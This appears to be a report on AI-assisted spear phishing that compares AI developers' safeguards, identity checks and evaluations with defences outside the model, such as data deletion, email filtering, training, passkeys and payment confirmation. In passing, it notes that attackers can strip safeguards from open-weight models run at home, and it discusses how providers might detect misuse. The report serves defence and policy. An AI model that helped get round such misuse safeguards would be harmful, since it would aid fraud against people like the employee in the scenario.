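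Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company verifies identity for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities or routine platform checks. Individuals need a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says only that the company occasionally asks users for more information, such as a government-issued ID.

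The strictest checks apply to security professionals who want fewer refusals. Individuals who join OpenAI's Daybreak programme must verify their identity, pay for an eligible plan and sign in with a physical security key. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and some safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program asks applicants to describe their security work.

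These programmes mainly concern hacking. The examples Anthropic gives of activities with both good and bad uses are exploiting software vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools, so it is unclear how much Anthropic's programme would help a company that wants to test whether its staff fall for phishing.

Honest users lose time, and sometimes access, when safeguards block their requests. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a request that Anthropic's safeguards blocked. Helton applied to the verification programme and was approved a few days later. Other people may not have an acceptable document, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. A criminal may still be able to pass the check by using a stolen identity or paying someone else to take it.

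### Sharing information between companies

If AI companies shared what they know, they could connect the parts of an attack that used several of their models, or recognise someone another company has banned.

In public, AI developers mostly share descriptions of misuse cases. *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (Insurance Journal, August 2025) reported that Anthropic had blocked attempts to draft tailored phishing emails and was publishing case studies to help others understand the risks. Other companies can learn from a case study what to look for, but they can't use it to tell whether a particular new customer is the person it describes.

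Sharing identities would be more useful but also more dangerous, because a penetration tester or journalist whom one company wrongly flagged could lose access to several services at once, without knowing where to appeal. The companies' usage policies don't provide for such sharing in fraud cases. Both companies say they report child sexual abuse material to outside bodies, but the policies make no similar commitment for phishing. Anthropic also promises not to share verification data beyond its fraud prevention partners unless the law requires it.

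### What open-weight models leave to developers

None of these measures works against an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. He can remove its safeguards, and nobody else has a record of the names he enters. The small models that Czybik and colleagues ran on their own hardware were good enough to personalise phishing, and the Llama model that gave fraudsters the most usable responses in the test by Mai and colleagues is about the same size. Developers can't recall these models, so they can no longer prevent phishing of that quality.

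Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. This requirement would cover companies that rent out access to open-weight models, but not a criminal who runs one on a home computer.

Commercial developers can still withhold whatever advantage their models have over open-weight ones. If the best commercial models write as well as the expert in Braunschweig, who led the small models by almost 14 percentage points, effective safeguards could deny attackers that lead for as long as open-weight models remain worse. The published cases also show that many criminals use commercial services even though they have alternatives. Some may lack the skill to run a model themselves, and others may not expect the provider to notice.

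The value of these safeguards therefore depends on the victim. Small models are already good enough for an attacker who wants a few dollars from each of many people. An attacker after the museum's $40,000 has more to gain from a better model but is harder to detect, because he needs to ask about only a handful of people.

### How should evaluations treat context?

Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Many have set risk thresholds, which are levels of ability or harm at which they consider extra protection necessary. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, found that most of these thresholds describe hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Meta also set a threshold for fraud, based on whether a model could automate a whole scam for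 far less than the black-market price.

The paper criticises thresholds that treat risk as yes or no, or that use vague words such as "meaningful". It also objects that developers often don't specify whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model used by a novice or an expert. What the attacker knows about the victim matters for the same reason.

Under the invented success rates for complements, the strong model would add one percentage point to the success rate in an evaluation that gives the models no facts about the target, and nine points in one that provides those facts.

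Estimating the real-world danger also requires knowing what share of attackers have facts about the victim. If 20% do, the average gain from the better model is 2.6 points. If easy research raises that share to 80%, the average gain is 7.4 points, even though the model writes no better.

The Berkeley researchers propose modelling such dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which variables influence others. For phishing, they treat realistic writing, personalisation, automation and the volume of attacks as separate factors, and also include defences such as email filters. In their illustration, the network estimates the probability that an employee opens a malicious email, and updates the estimate when there is new evidence about one factor, such as the cost of research.

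They also suggest measuring how much less accurate defences become when phishing is highly personalised. But they present the network as an example and don't estimate the actual risk. They acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts often disagree, and that someone would have to keep the network up to date.

An evaluation also needs a baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring a new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. According to the Berkeley paper, developers who compare each model only with earlier AI systems may gradually come to accept intolerable risks, because each increase looks small. For phishing, a person with a search engine would be a useful second baseline, because it doesn't change each time a company releases a better model.

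Evaluators could test the same model with no facts about the target, with public facts they supply, with facts the model finds through search, and with internal documents from a fictional organisation. Comparing the results would show whether a new model is more dangerous because it writes better or because it finds more information about the target.

Developers may not want to run the most realistic tests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that built a powerful phishing system from its own model might find it could not stop others from doing the same, and would then have to admit this or keep quiet. They therefore want outside organisations to lead this work and give early warning of attacks that combine several stages, from reading social media profiles to taking over an account.

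Safeguards need similar tests, because a model's refusal of one request is little evidence of what the provider would notice over a week. Evaluators could measure how many people an account can research and write to before the provider intervenes, and how many legitimate users, such as recruiters and fundraisers, would be stopped by the same threshold.

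## What can be done outside the AI model?

Dana's employer, its email provider and its bank can interrupt an attack no matter which model the attacker uses. They can leave less information for him to find, block his message, teach Dana to doubt it, or limit what happens if she believes it. Limiting the damage is the most dependable because it works even if nobody notices anything wrong with the message.

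### Publishing less about staff

The museum could take Dana's job title off its staff page and announce the storage project only after paying the contractor. A search would then not show who pays the invoices or provide a good pretext for sending her one. This costs almost nothing, although suppliers and donors might have more trouble finding the right person.

Click rates in the Braunschweig experiment suggest that an attacker emailing 1,000 employees would get roughly 59 clicks instead of 104 if the employees disappeared from search results and he could send them only generic emails. The difference might be larger with a stronger model.

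Removing only some of the information may achieve much less. The people with the longest profiles clicked least on personalised emails, and Czybik and colleagues conclude that a lot of public information isn't necessarily a weakness. It probably matters more whether an attacker can find the one or two facts he needs for his pretext, such as who approves Dana's payments.

Czybik and colleagues point out that universities and public bodies often can't remove names, roles or email addresses, because they have to be transparent and people need to reach their staff. The researchers recommend removing only unnecessary details. For example, a university could name the head of each department without publishing every reporting line. The most successful emails in the Texas experiment used information about who reported to whom.

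### Deletion rights and data brokers

The museum has no control over data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them. This information can include home addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and precise locations, according to *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an advisory from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy.

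California's Delete Act requires brokers to register with the state and to delete people's data on request. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single request to all registered brokers, now more than 650, through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), it works like this:

1. A resident proves that she lives in California, using a separate state system.
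2. She enters her name, email address, phone number and, if she likes, other identifiers such as her car's identification number.
3. DROP turns these into scrambled codes that nobody in the state government can read.
4. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and compares the codes, so it learns whose data to delete only if it already has that person's details.
5. The broker reports the result, which the resident can look up.

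Since 1 August, data brokers have had to collect new deletion requests at least every 45 days, according to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*. JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* notes that brokers have 90 days to act and must keep suppression lists so that they don't collect or resell the same data later. The penalty is $200 per request per day, according to Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million.

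Compliance started slowly. White, in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*, reported that 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week. By early October, more than 550,000 people had signed up, roughly 1.4% of the state's population. Of those people, 99% had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers.

California lawmakers have also passed a bill that shortens the 45-day cycle to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*. Currently, when someone asks any business to delete their data, the business can keep what it obtained from third parties. A separate law will require businesses to delete that data too from 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*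 (2026).

DROP would do little to protect Dana from the fake payment request, even if she lived in California. It doesn't cover the museum's own website, and brokers may keep information from public records. Some brokers sell business contacts, but they are unlikely to know about the storage project. Deletion should help more against criminals who buy lists of likely victims, or who use a person's address and date of birth to impersonate them to a bank. CalPrivacy has counted deletions rather than frauds prevented, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

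In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It allows organisations to use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation). It also gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations, although legal duties and freedom of expression can override it. The GDPR is broader than the Delete Act because it covers staff pages as well as data brokers, but it offers no single platform for sending an erasure request to every broker.

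The Braunschweig experiment took place under the GDPR, and the researchers still found public information about half the employees. The law restrains organisations that publish or sell data without a good reason, but it doesn't make ordinary professional information private, and criminals won't delete copies they already have.

Nobody can take back leaked data, so the best protection is to store less data in the first place. The museum could delete old invoices and the CVs of people it didn't hire. The harm from a leak also depends on how long the information stays useful. Knowing that a deposit is due on Friday is little use to a thief a month later, and the museum can change a password in minutes, but Dana's date of birth will never change. Once a fact like that has leaked, nobody should accept it as proof of identity.

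### Why filters can't rely on the wording

The university's commercial spam filter and threat management system in Braunschweig flagged only one of the 3,949 phishing emails that Czybik and colleagues sent. They had put their server on the spam filter's whitelist so that the emails would arrive, which probably removed clues that a criminal's unfamiliar server would have given. The result mainly suggests that the text contained very few signs of phishing that the filter could detect, not that filters miss 99.97% of real attacks.

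Filters do much better in ordinary use. Bethany and colleagues report that over 60 days, the Texas university's security systems automatically detected 18,693 phishing attempts and missed 934 that led to incidents. That is a failure rate of around 5%, not counting attacks that nobody noticed. Most of the attempts were probably generic, so the rate for targeted emails may be higher.

Wording is of little use to either email filters or AI developers in detecting phishing, because a good phishing email reads like a genuine one. A model can also write a different email for each recipient, so a filter can't use the wording of one to recognise the next.

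A stricter filter would block more genuine email. The Texas university's system delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days. If a filter wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of them, the university would lose about 30,000 messages, or more than 300 a day.

Checks on an email's sender don't depend on how well the attacker writes. The museum can publish a list of the servers that may send email from its domain and have them sign each message. With a standard called DMARC, it can ask other email systems to reject messages that fail both checks. This makes it hard to forge Ruth's exact address. However, a thief can register a domain that differs from the museum's by one letter, and his emails will pass the checks for that domain.

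A record of who normally writes to whom can expose such an address, because "Ruth" has never used it before. Other clues include a domain that is two days old or a link to a server that has hosted other phishing pages. A better model can't give a new domain a history. But new suppliers also write from unfamiliar addresses, so adding a warning is often better than blocking the message. Bethany and colleagues cite a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees in which warnings made people less susceptible to phishing.

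Emails from the same campaign may share a sender, a server or a link even when every text is different. In Braunschweig, once someone had spotted the pattern, they could have identified the emails by the names of the invented senders alone. Security teams can then remove messages that have already arrived. The Texas university blocked 752,087 phishing emails in 90 days and removed another 40,944 after delivery. Reports from employees can start this process, but the people surveyed by Francia and colleagues were less inclined to report the most personalised emails.

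Checks on the sender don't stop lateral phishing, so a filter has to look for unusual behaviour. In a 2019 study, Ho, Cidon and colleagues built a detector that used an email's recipients, its text and how common the linked website was. It raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails. But it would have very little to detect if a thief in Ruth's mailbox wrote only to Dana, whom Ruth emails every day, and asked for a payment without including a link.

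The remaining clues may be outside the email, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar country or a new mailbox rule that hides replies. In one lateral phishing incident at the Texas university, attackers created mailbox rules to conceal their activity, targeted senior people, and tried to divert payments to an overseas account. The incident affected only seven accounts, but dealing with it took more than 2,000 hours and cost an estimated $73,500.

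### How much does training help?

Phishing training reduced clicks only slightly in the best large experiment. Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025). Each employee received about one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked on a link in an email saw only an error message. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw a training page. The page was either static text or an interactive exercise, and it either gave general advice or explained the warning signs in that email.

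Training lowered the odds of clicking on a later email by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The average click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of email made a far greater difference, as these examples show:

| Subject of the email | Click rate without training | Click rates in the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
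| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Suppose training lowers the share of employees who click on a phishing email from 10% to 8.3%. At a museum with 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks falls from 88% to 82%. Training may prevent some clicks, but at least one would still be likely. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees clicked at least once during the eight months.

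One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the training. They completed only 24% of the sessions and ended more than half within ten seconds. Among employees who received interactive training, those who completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who didn't. This might be because conscientious people are more likely to finish the exercise. But people who completed static training did no better than those who didn't, which suggests the interactive exercise itself may have helped.

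The employees also had to take a general security course once a year. Those who had finished it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison wasn't randomised, and nobody was exempt from the course, so it can't rule out a small lasting benefit.

### Why do some studies find a larger benefit?

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report that the share of successful attacks halved within six months. In their study, more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails in 2024. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, so they couldn't just close the page as employees in San Diego did.

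Compulsory training may well work better, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. Success rates for the 31 types of email ranged from 0% to 36%, so the average could fall only because later emails were easier to spot. Many employees were also on holiday in July and August. Ho, Mirian and colleagues warn that differences between emails can easily hide or exaggerate the effect of training unless a control group receives the same emails.

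Their review of earlier research fits this explanation. Many studies that found clear benefits either took place in laboratories, where volunteers paid attention to the training, or tracked employees over time without a control group. In a randomised experiment at a company with about 14,000 employees, people who received voluntary training after clicking did worse than those who received none. A later, smaller experiment found a modest benefit, but emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing again worked just as well. Much of the effect may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

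Training might even encourage some people to click. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 phishing exercises involving 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked in one exercise, and therefore saw a training page, 20.0% also clicked in the next, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked.

Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that people learned clicking had no bad consequences. Since everyone who clicked saw the page, the study can't separate its effect from that of the click.

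The design of the page seems to matter. The increase largely disappeared when the page explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, or clearly encouraged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email made the increase slightly larger. This raises doubts about training people to spot flaws, especially now that models can write emails with hardly any.

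There is little evidence on training people with personalised examples. Czybik and colleagues recommend it but didn't test it. In San Diego, training pages that discussed the specific email had no consistent advantage over general ones, but they weren't tailored to the employee's job. Francia and colleagues propose comparing role-specific training with generic training. They also suggest teaching employees that personal details don't prove a message is genuine, and that they should check requests through a website or contact they already know.

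That advice would help Dana more than a list of common spelling mistakes. The main drawback of training is the time it takes employees. If a yearly course takes half an hour, an organisation with 20,000 employees spends 10,000 hours a year on it. Experts still disagree about whether simulated phishing is worth the effort, and Dawkins and Haney call its effectiveness a "hotly-debated topic" in *Beyond the Click*. Training might also lead people to report attacks sooner, a benefit that click rates don't capture and that Ho, Mirian and colleagues didn't measure.

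### Signing in without a password to steal

If Dana types her password into a fake page, the thief can use it on the real one. A code sent to her phone makes this harder, but the fake page can ask for the code too, and the thief can enter it before it expires. A passkey, which replaces the password with a cryptographic key on her device, avoids both problems:

1. When Dana sets up the passkey, her device creates two linked keys. The website stores the public key, while her device or password manager keeps the private one.
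2. When she signs in, the website sends a random challenge.
3. Her browser checks the website's address and offers only a passkey that belongs to it. Once Dana approves, her device uses the private key to sign the challenge.
4. The website uses the public key to check the signature.

On a fake website, the browser finds no passkey for the address, and Dana has no password to type in. Even if the email convinces her that the page is genuine, the browser still compares addresses, and neither a better model nor more information about Dana changes the result.

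Physical security keys use the same principle. In a study Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted ones, while no one who used only security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues also consider security keys a better investment than training, and say the same of password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. They acknowledge that both can be difficult to introduce and use.

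Attackers can still get around a passkey. If Dana loses her phone, the website may let her back in with a code sent by email or text message, and a thief can trick her into giving him the code. Malicious software on her computer might also steal the session after she signs in.

The thief could also phone the help desk, pretend to be Dana and ask for a new way to sign in. If the help desk checks callers by asking for their date of birth or their manager's name, target-specific context is enough to get in, and sometimes the thief may not even need that. In 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the company that ran its help desk, alleging that staff had given passwords to a hacker who simply called and asked for them. Clorox put the damage from the 2023 attack at about $380 million, and Cognizant denied responsibility.

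A safer help desk would call Dana back on a number it already has, or ask Ruth to confirm the request in person. Either check slows recovery for employees who really have lost their phones, so organisations may be tempted to skip it.

### Confirming payments through a second channel

A passkey wouldn't stop the fraud against Dana, because she would sign in to the museum's real bank account and make the payment herself. The museum needs a rule for requests to pay a new account or change a supplier's bank details:

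1. Dana doesn't pay or reply to the email.
2. She calls the contractor on the number in the signed contract, not one from the email.
3. The contractor confirms or denies the new account details.
4. A colleague checks that she made the call, then approves the payment.

Even a perfect email can then only lead to a phone call to someone the thief doesn't control, so knowing what "CSM" means, how Ruth writes or when the deposit is due doesn't help him. At the average American wage, a five-minute call costs about $2.90 of Dana's time. If the call always exposes a fraud, it is worth making before a $40,000 payment as long as more than about one request in 14,000 is fraudulent.

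The rule fails if Dana uses a phone number from the email, or if the thief supplied the number when the museum first hired the contractor. It also fails if she accepts an incoming call as confirmation, since the caller could be using a cloned voice. A colleague's approval adds no protection if the colleague approves everything, or has received the same convincing email and doesn't check further. Urgency is probably the greatest weakness, because people are most likely to break the rule when their supervisor seems to want an exception. Ruth should therefore tell Dana in advance that she will never ask for an exception.

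Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account before making a transfer. This check could reveal that the account doesn't belong to the contractor, but a thief can explain the mismatch in his email or use an account with a similar name.

If Dana pays anyway, the museum may struggle to get the money back, because she authorised the transfer. Reimbursement rules often distinguish between payments that a thief makes and payments that he tricks the customer into making. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many consumers, very small businesses and small charities for the second kind, up to £85,000 per claim. This shifts the loss to the banks but doesn't recover the money from the thief.

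### Giving each account less power

Czybik and colleagues consider technical limits on the damage an attack can do the most reliable protection. They recommend giving each person and program only the access their work requires (the principle of least privilege) and dividing networks into separate parts so that an intruder can't easily move between them.

The museum's bank could, for example, let Dana prepare payments of any size but approve only those below $1,000. The bank's system would enforce the limit even if a thief deceived Dana, so the thief would have to deceive a second person to get the $40,000. If the night guard can't open the finance folder, a thief who takes over his account can't read the invoices there. So least privilege can keep internal context from an attacker as well as limit what he can do.

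These limits tend to weaken over time. People keep their old access when they change jobs, and administrators need broad access to do their work. A thief can also stay under a payment limit by asking for several payments of $900. In a small museum, the only other person who can approve payments may be on holiday, and staff will soon make exceptions to a limit that regularly delays urgent bills.

### Comparing the defences

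In the table, "capability" includes getting a message delivered, and "consequence" means what follows if the deception succeeds.

| Defence | What it acts on | Strength of evidence | Does it still work if models improve? | Does it still work if information leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing less about staff | Context | Weak: indirect evidence from phishing experiments | Partly, but models may infer what is missing | Not for the leaked facts |
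| Deletion rights and data-broker rules | Context | Good that brokers delete data, none on whether this reduces fraud | Yes for deleted data, but not for what remains public | Not for data that has already leaked |
| Keeping less data that could leak | Context | Clear reasoning, but little measurement | Yes | Only against future leaks |
| Filtering by wording | Capability | Moderate that it is unreliable | Less and less | Less well, because emails can look more genuine |
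| Filtering by sender, relationship and infrastructure | Capability | Moderate: data from real organisations | Mostly | Mostly, unless the attacker gets a working account |
| Training | Capability and context, by making people harder to convince | Strong that the usual kinds have a small effect | Probably less well | Probably less well |
| Passkeys | Consequence | Strong for sign-in, weaker for account recovery | Yes | Yes, unless account recovery relies on leaked facts |
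| Confirming payments through a second channel | Consequence | Clear reasoning, but little measurement | Yes, if the employee calls a known number | Yes, if the attacker doesn't control the second channel |
| Least privilege | Consequence and internal context | Clear reasoning, but little measurement | Yes, within the limits it sets | Yes, within the limits it sets |
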